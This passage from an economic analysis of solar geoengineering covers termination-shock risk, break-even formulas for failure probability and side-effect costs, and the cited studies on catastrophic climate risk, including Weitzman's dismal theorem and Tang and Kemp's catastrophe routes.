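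Assuming a fixed probability is also a problem, because the temptation to abandon a programme probably changes as it grows. Stopping does almost no harm in the first few years but a great deal later. If the yearly risk of failure were 1% for 30 years and then fell to 0.1% as the danger of stopping became obvious, the chance of a failure in years 31–80 would be under 4%, compared with 29% if the risk stayed at 1%.

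Estrada and colleagues have a serious reason not to assume such an improvement. Governments would probably turn to geoengineering only after failing to cooperate on emissions, which is in some ways simpler, and governments that have failed at that may be bad at keeping any long commitment. In the abstract of *The Geoengineering Put*, a 2026 paper on asset prices, the risk of a shock instead comes from the accumulating carbon itself.

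Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks*, argue that neither a smooth path of spraying nor a fixed risk of interruption can represent the politics. Particles cool the planet within a few years, about as fast as governments change, so a bad season can affect the next decision about spraying. In the paper's open review, the climate scientist Daniele Visioni objected that researchers had already simulated sudden stops, phase-outs and different amounts of cooling. Sanderson and colleagues agreed and removed a sentence that said otherwise, but maintained that such studies fix the interruption in advance instead of letting the climate and political decisions influence each other.

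### Whether anyone would let it stop

Estrada and colleagues show how low the failure risk has to be, but not how likely failure is. Parker and Irvine addressed that question by looking for events that could stop a programme and asking what else would have to go wrong before the planet warmed.

An attacker would have to disable most of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft, probably spread over many airfields. A cyberattack might do this all at once. Even then, governments would have months to repair or replace the fleet, and any capable country could keep spare aircraft. Parker and Irvine assume that the equipment would cost about $50 billion, plus $12.5 billion a year to run, so several countries could afford a backup. They point out that the European Union, China and Russia all built their own satellite navigation systems although they could already use the American one.

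An economic collapse would have to be enormous to make a solar geoengineering programme unaffordable. Parker and Irvine calculate that world output would need to fall by more than 90% before a $50 billion programme cost the 20 largest economies 1% of their remaining output. The Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%, and the First World War and the influenza pandemic together by 13%. Nuclear war or a far worse pandemic could still end a programme, and temperatures would then rebound when people were already struggling to survive.

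Estrada and colleagues' calculations do not fit that case well. They assume that, apart from climate damage, the world economy stays on its fast growth path whatever ended the programme. After a nuclear war the economy would be much smaller, so the same percentage loss would amount to fewer dollars, even though the survivors would be less able to bear it.

Geoengineering would be stopped suddenly on purpose only if its opponents preferred a sudden end to a gradual one and could prevent every other capable country from taking over. Parker and Irvine compare these opponents to people who opposed a nuclear power station but, once it is running, want a careful shutdown and not a meltdown. In an interview quoted in the online discussion *Termination shock analysis*, David Keith says that "sudden termination effectively requires unanimity" among countries of significant size.

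Parker and Irvine's argument is more persuasive about accidents and local disasters than about politics. Alan Robock told Carbon Brief in 2018 that "unreasonable policy decisions are made all the time". Anthony Jones of the University of Exeter said that Parker and Irvine had not covered a programme run by one country or a small group without international consent, which would be more likely to end early. Parker and Irvine themselves cite the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident as cases where societies neglected precautions they could have taken.

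People might also turn against a programme that was working. Keys, Barnes and colleagues (2022), in *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment*, point out that natural swings in local weather could hide its benefits for years. People in a region that kept getting hotter by chance might conclude that the particles had failed. Stopping for this reason would do little harm early in the programme but could cause rapid warming after several decades, although other countries would by then have strong reasons to continue.

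In June 2026 the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valerie Masson-Delmotte published an opinion article in the Guardian headlined *'Termination shock': trust our expert warnings on geoengineering's planetary risks*. Pierrehumbert was among the commentators whose earlier warnings Parker and Irvine had tried to answer, so eight years of debate had not settled the matter. Climate scientists' expertise is a very good reason to believe that stopping a large programme would cause a dangerous rebound. It is a much weaker guide to whether governments would let that happen, a question on which engineers and historians of war and alliances have at least as much to offer.

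Backup fleets would also make a programme hard to stop when there was good reason to stop it. If several powerful countries could each keep the spraying going, a poor country whose rains had failed could not end it, and the others could cite the danger of a rebound as a reason to continue. Parker and Irvine accept that this could leave even a majority of countries unable to end a programme that was harming them. Spare aircraft would therefore lower p but make some of the side effects in S last longer.

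## How much side-effect risk high and low damage estimates can justify

If climate damages follow the curve in the worked example, cooling the planet from 2.5°C of warming to 1.5°C would lower expected cost as long as the side effects did less than about $1.7 trillion of harm a year. Under one of the lowest published damage curves, the limit is about $0.7 trillion a year. Both figures come from the break-even formula and assume the programme cannot fail. Except where a named study reports them, the break-even figures below are this report's own calculations from other people's numbers.

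### One degree of cooling

If world output is $110 trillion and the yearly loss is 0.4% of output times the square of the warming in °C, 2.5°C of warming costs 2.5% of output, or $2.75 trillion a year. At 1.5°C the loss is 0.9%, or $0.99 trillion, so one degree of cooling saves $1.76 trillion a year. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* puts the running cost at $18 billion a year, which reduces the saving only slightly, to $1.74 trillion.

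Bronsther and Xu's highest estimate of the harm from side effects, $809 billion a year, is less than half as large. With these damages, cooling passes the test even if side effects are certain to cause that much harm.

A lower damage estimate reverses the result. The $809 billion is 0.74% of world output, so 1°C of cooling has to save at least that much. If damages rise with the square of warming, going from 2.5°C to 1.5°C removes 64% of the loss, and cooling is justified only if 2.5°C of warming costs more than about 1.15% of output. If damages rise linearly, the same cooling removes only 40% of the loss, which raises the threshold to 1.84%.

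The table applies the test to damage estimates from earlier sections. The entries for Howard and Sterner use an assumed quadratic curve through their figures for 3°C.

| Damage estimate | Yearly saving from one degree of cooling | Saving divided by $809 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tol, quadratic curve | $0.75 trillion | 0.9 |
| Tol, straight line | $0.88 trillion | 1.1 |
| DICE, 2024 version | $1.5 trillion | 1.9 |
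| Worked example | $1.76 trillion | 2.2 |
| Howard and Sterner, preferred range | $3.5–6.2 trillion | 4.3–7.6 |
| Bilal and Känzig, at 20% per degree | $22 trillion | 27 |

The saving is larger than the harm from side effects under only one of Tol's two curves, although both fit the same evidence about equally well. It is larger than the harm under every other estimate in the table, and under Bilal and Känzig's it is far larger than any published estimate of side effects.

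The comparison also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that $809 billion is the harm from one degree of cooling. If harm grows in proportion to cooling and the figure describes a 2°C programme, one degree would do about $405 billion of harm. If it describes half a degree, one degree would do $1.62 trillion of harm, leaving only about $140 billion of the $1.76 trillion saving. The harm would exceed the saving if the figure describes less than about 0.46°C of cooling.

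The margin also narrows if particles prevent less damage than the change in temperature implies. If they prevent only half of it, the saving falls to $880 billion, which is still slightly more than $809 billion. If they prevent less than about 46%, the saving drops below $809 billion.

The less likely a side effect is, the more it can cost under the formula. With $1.74 trillion of room, the formula justifies a 10% chance of side effects that cost $17 trillion a year, about 16% of world output. With a saving of $22 trillion, it justifies a 20% chance of losing an entire year's output. Many people would refuse that gamble whatever the estimate of climate damage.

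Extending the test to the end of the century barely changes the limit. In the worked example, cooling that builds up to 1°C by 2100 saves $43 trillion in present value at a 3% discount rate. Side effects that grow in proportion to the cooling would cancel this saving if they cost about 1.7% of output per degree, compared with the single-year limit of $1.74 trillion, or 1.6% of output.

### The chance of failure

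So far the programme has been perfectly reliable. To see how much risk of failure the damage totals can justify, set the side effects and running cost to zero and solve the break-even formula for p:

p* = (D0 − D1) / (F − D1)

The numerator is the damage that successful cooling avoids compared with no geoengineering, and the denominator is how much more damage occurs if it fails than if it succeeds. For a world that never cuts emissions, Estrada and colleagues estimate total damage of $868 trillion without geoengineering and $393 trillion if geoengineering works throughout.

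| When the programme fails | Damage if it fails | Calculation | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $1,001 trillion | 475 / 608 | 78% |
| 2050 | $3,698 trillion | 475 / 3,305 | 14% |

Risking an early failure looks worthwhile even when failure is three times as likely as success, because failing in 2030 is only 15% worse than never having tried. Each figure is the chance of one failure at a known date, not a yearly risk, so it can't be compared with the limit of about 0.5% a year that Estrada and colleagues found by considering every possible date.

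A risk of failure also reduces the side-effect costs that the programme can justify. If the programme could not fail, these totals would justify side effects costing up to $475 trillion. Each percentage point of failure risk lowers that limit by $33 trillion if the failure would come in 2050, or by $6 trillion if it would come in 2030.

### Why doubling the damages leaves the odds unchanged

Doubling every climate loss, or making each one ten times larger or smaller, leaves the break-even chance at 78% or 14%, because the top and bottom of the fraction change by the same factor.

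Supporters of geoengineering often argue that higher climate damages justify accepting more risk. That reasoning doesn't work for termination shock if the shock does its harm through warming, because a damage function that assigns high damages to 3°C also assigns high damages to a sudden return to 3°C. Someone who raises the damage estimate and then accepts a greater chance of failure has to explain why the damage from failure would not rise too.

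The result is different when side effects stay the same size. In the next table, climate losses vary, but side effects always cost $100 trillion, an invented figure, and the failure always happens in 2050.

| Climate losses compared with Estrada's totals | Largest tolerable side effects, with no risk of failure | Break-even chance of failure, no side effects | Break-even chance of failure, $100 trillion of side effects |
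|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $119 trillion | 14% | 2% |
| One half | $238 trillion | 14% | 8% |
| The same | $475 trillion | 14% | 11% |
| Double | $951 trillion | 14% | 13% |

Higher damages make the fixed side effects less important, so the tolerable chance of failure rises, but it never exceeds 14%, however large the damages. A higher damage estimate justifies more risk only where the harm does not grow with it.

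Skin cancer caused by ozone loss clearly meets that condition. Lost rainfall may not. If a damage estimate is high because farming is very sensitive to the weather, a weaker monsoon would also cost more.

Raising only the estimate of catastrophic damage can strengthen or weaken the case for geoengineering, depending largely on how quickly the masked warming returns when geoengineering ends. Estrada and colleagues find that if emission cuts begin in 2030 and the warming returns over 15 years, geoengineering produces gains of $77 trillion to $122 trillion for every catastrophe threshold and loss they tried. These gains depend much more on the slow return of warming than on a high damage estimate.

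### What geoengineering has to beat

Before any of these totals existed, Goes, Tuana and Keller (2011) published *The economics (or lack thereof) of aerosol geoengineering*. Their analysis had very high climate damages, but they still found that replacing emission cuts with particles fails a cost-benefit test under most of the assumptions they tried. Bickel and Agrawal rebuilt their model, got results close to the original, and then asked a different question. The figures here come from that reconstruction.

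Goes and colleagues modified DICE in several ways, including less discounting in the long run and a new damage function that accounts for the speed of warming. In an early draft of their reply, Bickel and Agrawal reported that the modified model put the damage from uncontrolled emissions at almost $115 trillion over 200 years, compared with $22.5 trillion in the standard version. The popular argument implies that this fivefold increase in damages should have made geoengineering look very attractive.

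Higher damage estimates didn't strengthen the case for geoengineering in the study by Goes and colleagues, because they compared it with the best possible emission cuts, and higher damages justify deeper cuts. In their baseline, the world cuts emissions by 25% in 2015 and 40% by 2025, and warming stays below 2°C. In the alternative, the world never cuts emissions and offsets all the heating with particles. That programme may end after 50 years, in 2065, and the world then does nothing about the warming that follows.

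Goes and colleagues averaged outcomes over 6,300 combinations of climate sensitivity, damages and the cost of cutting emissions. Their break-even chance of abandonment has the same form as p* above, but uses expected welfare instead of dollars and the best emission cuts instead of inaction. In Bickel and Agrawal's reconstruction, geoengineering fails if the chance of abandonment is above about 15%, even without side effects. If abandonment is impossible, geoengineering fails once side effects cost more than 0.74% of world output, compared with the limit of about 0.60% that Goes and colleagues had found.

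These side-effect figures are for a programme that offsets a doubling of carbon dioxide, or roughly 3°C of warming. By coincidence, $809 billion is also 0.74% of today's output, but the 0.74% here applies to about three times as much cooling.

Bickel and Agrawal thought the choice was odd. They asked why a world able to start cutting emissions in 2015 would be unable to start in 2065, and why a war could stop particle injection but never the emission cuts. They then used the same model with different options.

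| Choice | When geoengineering passes |
|---|---|
| Particles and no emission cuts, or the best emission cuts | Chance of abandonment up to 15%, with no side effects |
| The same, but the world starts cutting emissions if it abandons the particles | Chance of abandonment up to 89%, with no side effects |
| The same as the original choice, but one event could end either policy | Any chance of abandonment, if side effects cost less than 0.11% of output |
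| Moderate cooling with emission cuts, or emission cuts alone | Even if abandonment is certain, as long as side effects cost less than 0.7% of output |
| Particles and no emission cuts, or no policy at all | Almost every combination of risk and side effects that Goes and colleagues considered |

Moderate cooling here means offsetting 1 watt per square metre, about half of the heating that remains under the emission cuts.

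The effect of discounting depends on what geoengineering is compared with. With the higher rates in standard DICE, geoengineering without emission cuts does better than the best emission cuts even if it is certain to be abandoned, provided side effects cost less than 0.5% of output. This is because the abandonment is 50 years away, while emission cuts cost money now. But when the alternative is no policy, the higher rates make geoengineering less attractive, because its side effects start early and much of its benefit comes later.

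Bickel and Agrawal's criticism is persuasive, though the 89% deserves less weight than the other results. It assumes that a world that has just lost its cooling programme, perhaps in a war, would cut emissions by a quarter immediately and by 40% ten years later. Goes and colleagues still have a strong case against using particles instead of cutting emissions. Their results are much less informative about using particles alongside the cuts, as many supporters propose.

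The exchange also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether failure is worse than never trying. In Goes and colleagues' model, damages jump to slightly more than 6% of output after the programme ends, then fall back to the level they would have reached without it. Bickel and Agrawal calculate that an abandoned programme without side effects has a lower cumulative cost than doing nothing. Estrada and colleagues assume that a burst of fast warming raises the chance of catastrophe for the rest of the century. Much of the disagreement about F is therefore about whether the harm from a few years of very fast warming is temporary.

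### A small gain when technology might improve

*The Geoengineering Put*, published by Hartzmark and Shue in November 2026, allows the rest of the economy to respond. In its model, governments tax carbon, companies choose how much fossil fuel to produce, and inventors look for better technology. Two breakthroughs are possible. Cheap clean energy, such as fusion, arrives after 40 years on average, and carbon removal on a very large scale after 50.

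Geoengineering starts when warming reaches 2°C, because a country that suffers badly from heat would otherwise act alone. In the model this happens at a carbon dioxide concentration of about 512 parts per million (ppm), compared with 427 ppm today. From then on the programme holds the temperature at 2°C. It has a 0.5% chance of ending each year and can never restart. If it ends, the masked warming returns at once, and the economy permanently loses a share of its productivity:

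Γ = 1 − exp(−0.0498 × E^2.5)

E is the masked warming in °C. The loss is 1% at 600 ppm, 5.4% at 700 ppm and 12.5% at 800 ppm, where the programme is masking about 1.5°C. Hartzmark and Shue consider 12.5% pessimistic because it is added to the ordinary damage from the returning warmth, but they acknowledge that nobody has good evidence for the size of this loss.

Having geoengineering available makes people as well off today as consuming 0.015% more every year would. If the world reaches 2°C without a breakthrough, the gain is 0.193%. In the model's $100 trillion economy, these gains are roughly $15 billion a year today and $193 billion a year when the programme starts.

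| Assumption | Gain today | Gain when the programme starts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.015% | 0.193% |
| Climate damages 1.5 times as high | 0.010% | 0.239% |
| Carbon tax at half the social cost of carbon | 0.038% | 0.296% |
| Breakthroughs more likely, whatever the rewards for inventors | 0.008% | 0.168% |
| No breakthroughs | 0.221% | 0.559% |
| Permanent loss of 25% at 800 ppm | 0.012% | 0.163% |
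| Yearly termination risk of 4%, with larger losses at moderate concentrations | −0.006% | −0.073% |

Today's gain is small largely because a breakthrough often comes before the programme is due to start. If breakthroughs are impossible, today's gain is almost 15 times as large.

Geoengineering does harm in the last row, where Hartzmark and Shue changed two assumptions together. They cut the programme's expected life from 200 years to 25 and made losses rise sooner as masked warming builds up. By their formula, the loss at 600 ppm rises from 1% to about 2.8%, while the loss at 800 ppm stays at 12.5%. Neither change alone reversed the result as seen from today.

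The result also reverses under the baseline assumptions if carbon dioxide passes 831 ppm before any breakthrough. The programme would then be masking about 1.6°C of warming, and the danger of stopping would outweigh the benefit of continued cooling.

### Higher damages, lower value today

Hartzmark and Shue's higher-damage case only partly supports the popular argument. Making climate damages 1.5 times as high reduces today's gain by about a third but increases the gain at the start of the programme by about a quarter. The paper does not explain the difference.

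Higher damages probably make the world less likely to need geoengineering. Governments in the model set the carbon tax equal to the damage from emitting another tonne, so higher damages mean higher taxes and lower emissions. Higher taxes also increase the rewards for inventors, which should bring breakthroughs sooner. If the world still reaches 2°C without a breakthrough, each degree of avoided warming is worth more than it would be if damages were lower.

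Other results in the table fit this explanation. Today's gain rises when carbon taxes are too low and falls when breakthroughs are more likely. Dividing today's gain by the gain at the start of the programme gives a rough idea of how distant and uncertain the need for the programme is. The ratio is 8% in the baseline, 4% with higher damages, 13% with half the carbon tax and 40% without breakthroughs.

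If this inference is right, the result depends on governments responding to bad news about the climate by raising carbon taxes. If they don't, higher damages could easily raise today's gain as well. The higher-damage case also leaves the permanent loss from termination unchanged, so part of the harm from failure does not grow with the damage estimate. The scaling result implies that this favours geoengineering.

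### Side effects missing from the model

Hartzmark and Shue include side effects as a reason a programme might end, but not as a cost while it runs. They acknowledge that adding this cost would make geoengineering less attractive in every case.

The omission could reverse the result because the gains are so small. If one degree of cooling causes $809 billion of harm, side effects would cost 0.74% of output per degree, or 0.19% once the programme was offsetting about a quarter of a degree of warming. That is already as large as the entire gain at the start of the programme. This comparison is rough, because the harm would begin near zero and end with the programme, whereas the gain is an average over all future years. Still, side effects well below the highest published estimate could outweigh the gain.

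This also weakens the paper's case for acting early. Of the starting dates Hartzmark and Shue tried, today is the best, with enough cooling to prevent all further warming. The gain is about 0.15% of consumption, ten times the baseline. But a programme that starts today would have the most time to cause side effects, and the calculation sets their cost at zero.

Even with both breakthroughs, a large programme could not end quickly. The model limits carbon removal to 15 billion tonnes a year, which lowers the concentration by 1.92 ppm a year. Getting from 650 ppm back to 512 ppm would take 72 years even if emissions stopped immediately. At a termination risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of a sudden stop in that time is about 30%, which leaves about a 70% chance of a safe ending. Hartzmark and Shue put the chance of a safe ending from 650 ppm lower, at 64%, because some emissions continue.

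A yearly risk of 0.5% is near the maximum that Estrada and colleagues' estimates can justify in a world without emission cuts, but well below the maximum for Hartzmark and Shue. Estrada and colleagues assume that emissions continue to rise for decades and that a late failure can cost more than half of world output. Hartzmark and Shue assume a well-chosen carbon tax, a good chance of new technology and a much smaller loss. Neither set of assumptions describes current policy very well.

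### The value of finding out

Meier and Traeger (2026), in *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*, point out that models which treat every input as known tend to show major benefits from solar geoengineering, but the results are highly sensitive to the assumed side effects and to how well the particles cool the planet. Meier and Traeger therefore study how the economic case changes when decision-makers are uncertain and expect to learn more.

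Finding out whether geoengineering would succeed can be worth more than the expected gain from deploying it without knowing. Suppose it has a 60% chance of gaining $40 trillion and a 40% chance of losing $50 trillion. The expected gain is $4 trillion, so someone who minimises expected cost would go ahead. If they could learn the outcome beforehand, they would go ahead only in the good case, and the expected gain would rise to $24 trillion, making the information worth $20 trillion. If the chance of success were 95%, the same information would be worth only $2.5 trillion, because it would rarely change the decision.

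Harding, Belaia and Keith made this calculation in *The value of information about solar geoengineering* (2022), using a version of DICE that includes emission cuts, carbon removal and geoengineering. The uncertain factor in their analysis is how well dimming the sun reverses the regional changes that greenhouse gases cause. Geoengineering can remove 99% of climate damage in the best of their five cases and 45% in the worst.

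Knowing the right answer in 2020 would have been worth about $9.3 trillion. Learning it in 2120 would be worth about $5 trillion, because the world will already have made many of the decisions it would have improved. Research can't remove all doubt, so Harding and colleagues also estimated the value of reducing the uncertainty by a third by 2030. They put it at about $4.5 trillion, while a large research programme would cost roughly $2 billion. Most of the benefit comes from lower climate damage rather than lower spending on emission cuts.

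In the same analysis, a planner who believes that geoengineering works perfectly, when it can remove less than half of the damage, cuts emissions too little and loses about $115 trillion. A planner who makes the opposite mistake gives up a technology that would have worked perfectly and loses about $95 trillion. In both cases, the planner never discovers the mistake.

The losses are much smaller if people learn in 2050 how well geoengineering works. Harding and colleagues estimate that overconfidence until then costs up to $1.9 trillion, and a moratorium on use until then about $10 trillion. The estimate for the moratorium is higher partly because their range of possibilities makes it likely that geoengineering works fairly well. They say they deliberately chose a range that underestimates its performance, but more pessimistic assumptions would still lower the estimated cost of the moratorium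 and raise that of overconfidence.

The $4.5 trillion is the value of learning how well cooling works, and it leaves out much of what people worry about. Harding and colleagues fix the combined cost of side effects and deployment at 0.1% of world output for each watt per square metre reflected, or about 0.13% per degree of cooling. If one degree of cooling did $809 billion of harm, the cost would be roughly six times as high. They found that modest changes to their figure made little difference to the best policy, but a sixfold increase is much larger. Their model also leaves out termination shock. Research that settled the questions about side effects and termination shock could be worth more than $4.5 trillion, or less if it only confirmed what planners already intended to do.

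Harding and colleagues' planner also acts for the whole world. They acknowledge that better knowledge could encourage one country to start geoengineering alone, and that this might provoke conflicts that cost more than the cooling saves. Even so, $4.5 trillion is so much larger than $2 billion that research looks worthwhile unless it makes a harmful deployment noticeably more likely.

### Assumptions that flip the verdict

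The limits in the table apply one at a time, so a programme close to several of them could fail overall even if it stays within each one.

| Test | Geoengineering passes if | Geoengineering fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling from 2.5°C to 1.5°C, side effects of $809 billion a year, quadratic damages | 2.5°C costs more than 1.15% of output | 2.5°C costs less than that |
| The same, with straight-line damages | 2.5°C costs more than 1.84% of output | 2.5°C costs less than that |
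| The same cooling, with the worked example's damages | $809 billion is the harm from more than 0.46°C of cooling | It is the harm from less cooling |
| The same cooling and damages, with imperfect particles | They prevent more than 46% of the damage that temperature implies | They prevent less |
| One failure in 2030, totals from Estrada and colleagues, no side effects | The chance of failure is below 78% | The chance is higher |
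| One failure in 2050, same totals, no side effects | The chance of failure is below 14% | The chance is higher |
| Either failure, with every climate loss doubled | The same limits apply | The same limits apply |
| Particles instead of the best emission cuts, Goes and colleagues' model, no side effects | The chance of abandonment is below 15%, or 89% if emission cuts can follow | The chance is higher |
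| Moderate cooling added to emission cuts, Bickel and Agrawal, abandonment certain | Side effects cost less than 0.7% of output for each doubling of carbon dioxide offset | Side effects cost more |
| Geoengineering available from 2°C, *The Geoengineering Put*, seen from today | The yearly termination risk is 0.5% | The risk is 4% and losses are larger at moderate concentrations |
| The same model, after the programme starts | Carbon dioxide stays below 831 ppm | It passes 831 ppm before any breakthrough |

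## Catastrophes, unknown odds and unequal losses

The break-even limits all come from multiplying each possible loss by its probability and summing the results worldwide. Critics object that a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average, that nobody knows the probabilities, and that a world total doesn't show who loses.

### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument about extremes in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He called its mathematical core the dismal theorem. The reasoning has four steps:

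1. An extra dollar matters more to poorer people. If η, the elasticity in the Ramsey rule, is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth.
2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary. Researchers have to estimate the spread from a limited record, which contains few catastrophes or none.
3. Allowing for this ignorance gives the probability distribution a fat tail, meaning that the odds of a disaster fall slowly as the disaster gets worse. A bell curve with a known spread has very thin tails. When the spread is only an estimate, the bell curve becomes a Student's t distribution, which has much fatter ones.
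4. If the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the odds fall, each worse disaster adds more to the expected value than the last, and the sum has no limit.

The table shows the race between value and odds, using invented probabilities. Each contribution is the value of an extra dollar times its probability.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution if the odds fall tenfold per row | Contribution if the odds fall a thousandfold per row |
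|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | 1 (odds of 1%) | 1 (odds of 1%) |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 0.1 (0.001%) |
| One thousandth | 1,000,000 | 100 (0.01%) | 0.01 (0.000001%) |

In symbols, let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, and f(y) its probability density. The expected value of an extra future dollar is proportional to

∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

As y falls, the first factor grows exponentially. The tail of a Student's t distribution shrinks only like a power of y, so the integral is infinite.

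Weitzman avoided the conclusion that the world should spend everything it has on preventing climate change by setting a minimum level of consumption, tied to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. This minimum makes the amount worth spending finite, but the theorem shows that the amount rises without limit as the assumed value of civilisation rises, however much data researchers collect.

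Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and η is 2. Weitzman calculates that if civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. Nobody has a good way to choose that multiple, and the same formula gives 33% for a multiple of 100 and 98% for 10,000. The multiple of 100 is roughly the value implied by what people pay to protect their own lives.

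### A 50% loss at 6°C

Weitzman also thought that the usual damage functions made extreme warming look far too harmless. Under the DICE curve of the time, 6°C of warming cost 8% of consumption and 12°C cost 26%. He cited research suggesting that at 11–12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where the worst heat of the year could kill a person within about six hours. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), he added a steep third term to the curve:

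D = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

D is the share of consumption lost and T is the warming in °C. He picked the constants so that the loss would be 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C.

| Warming | Loss under the DICE curve | Loss under Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

The curves are almost the same up to 3°C, where economists have some evidence. But if there is a 95% chance of 3°C and a 5% chance of 6°C, the expected loss is about 2.4% under the first curve and 5.3% under the second. The 6°C outcome contributes a sixth of the first figure and almost half of the second. Weitzman acknowledged that his numbers were guesses, and wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations.

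The odds of extreme warming are just as hard to estimate. Weitzman compared three probability curves for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. All three had the same median and the same chance of exceeding 4.5°C. If greenhouse gases stabilised at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance that warming would eventually reach 6°C was 18–20% under all three curves, but the chance of 12°C ranged from 0.02% with the thinnest tail to 2.3% with the fattest. Warming that large would take centuries or millennia, so it matters little for damage totals that stop in 2100.

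### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that the loss of welfare becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who accepted this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, and no society behaves like that. Even with a fat tail, the sum diverges only if, as in the table of invented odds, the tail is fat enough or η high enough that the value of losses grows faster than their probability falls.

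Weitzman averaged the thresholds for the most extreme 5% of results in 22 studies of climate sensitivity and allowed for extra greenhouse gases from thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming. Nordhaus pointed out that averaging the extremes of separate studies exaggerates the uncertainty, because independent studies taken together are more precise than any one of them. He derived an upper limit of about 12°C from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. The IPCC's 2021 assessment later narrowed the very likely range to 2–5°C, though that range excludes some of the slow feedbacks Weitzman had in mind.

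To assess the economic tail, Nordhaus examined changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of cases. The odds of larger falls declined quickly enough that the theorem would apply only if η were at least about 4, which he considered implausibly high.

The historical evidence is less reassuring than it looks. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus's own estimates imply a threshold of about 3.4, with a wide margin of error, and the η of 3 in Weitzman's 2012 base case is only slightly below that. Each collapse also happened in a country that could still trade with the rest of the world, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

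Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple basic ideas than to the technicalities, which is the most defensible version of his position. Nordhaus showed that the expected cost is infinite only under special assumptions, but even a finite expected cost can depend heavily on where the analyst cuts off the tail of the distribution.

Nordhaus's most useful point for geoengineering is that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they are the same under every option and cancel out of the comparison. The comparison therefore depends on how much each option changes the odds of catastrophe.

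### Catastrophes on both sides

In *Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, Zeckhauser and Wagner (2019) argue that unknowns make the expected cost of warming higher than estimates based on known effects alone, because pleasant surprises are hard to imagine. But the same reasoning applies to spraying particles into the stratosphere for a century. If the cost distributions for warming and geoengineering both have fat enough tails, both expected costs are infinite and the break-even formula can't rank them.

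Weitzman himself asked how the risk of extreme harm from climate change compares with the same risk from proposed solutions, including geoengineering. He thought putting particles in the atmosphere might prevent the highest temperatures quickly and cheaply in an emergency, but with largely unknown and possibly harmful consequences. He wanted much more research and doubted that geoengineering should be the first line of defence.

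Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, examined how aerosol injection could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define as the death of 10–25% of the world's population together with the disruption of a critical global system. They considered four routes:

- **Direct ecological harm.** They found no known mechanism that could cause a catastrophe by itself, but could not rule one out.
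- **Other disasters.** A programme could worsen a nuclear war or a severe solar storm, or conflict over the programme could contribute to a war.
- **Strain on vital systems.** Modest effects on harvests, disease and politics could combine and spread.
- **Hidden danger.** A second disaster could interrupt the programme and release the masked warming.

They were most worried about the last of these. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics for months or years. Governments trying to restore electricity and food supplies might not restart the spraying in time. After a nuclear war, smoke and the remaining particles would first cool the planet. Once both cleared, the masked warming would return to a world that had just lost several harvests.

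The odds of such disasters are highly uncertain. Tang and Kemp cite estimates of 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of a severe solar storm over roughly a decade. If those odds stayed constant, the chance over 80 years would be between 4% and 84%. In one model they cite, the risk of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year, or about 51% over 80 years. That yearly risk alone is higher than the yearly failure risk of about 0.5% that Estrada and colleagues could justify without emission cuts. Solar storms would add to it, though not every storm would stop a programme permanently.

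Parker and Irvine had argued that governments would have strong reasons to restart solar geoengineering if it were interrupted. Tang and Kemp counter with the example of Covid-19 vaccines. By one estimate, another 3 billion doses would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet production remained far too low. The example is fair evidence that governments fail to act even when the benefits far exceed the costs, but it is a weaker guide to whether an existing programme would be restarted, since a single country might be able to do that.

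Geoengineering could therefore make the likely outcomes better and the worst ones worse. In an invented example, a world without geoengineering has a 95% chance of losing 3% of its consumption and a 5% chance of losing 50%. With it, the world has a 99% chance of losing 1% and a 1% chance of losing 90%. The table shows the certain loss that would be as bad as each gamble.

| η | Without geoengineering | With geoengineering |
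|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected cost in dollars) | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 29.5% |

Geoengineering has a much lower expected cost in this example, but giving more weight to very large losses (a higher η) makes it the worse choice. With other numbers, the same weighting would make the case for geoengineering stronger than it is on expected cost alone. Someone who raises η because they fear extreme warming must also apply the higher value to the losses that would follow if geoengineering failed.

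Tang and Kemp consider the risk from a small, well-coordinated programme negligible, and the risk from a large one in a divided world serious. A large programme is also the most tempting response to extreme warming, so the version with the greatest risk of catastrophe may be the most likely to happen. Tang and Kemp do not claim, however, that geoengineering is worse than warming.

### Choosing without probabilities

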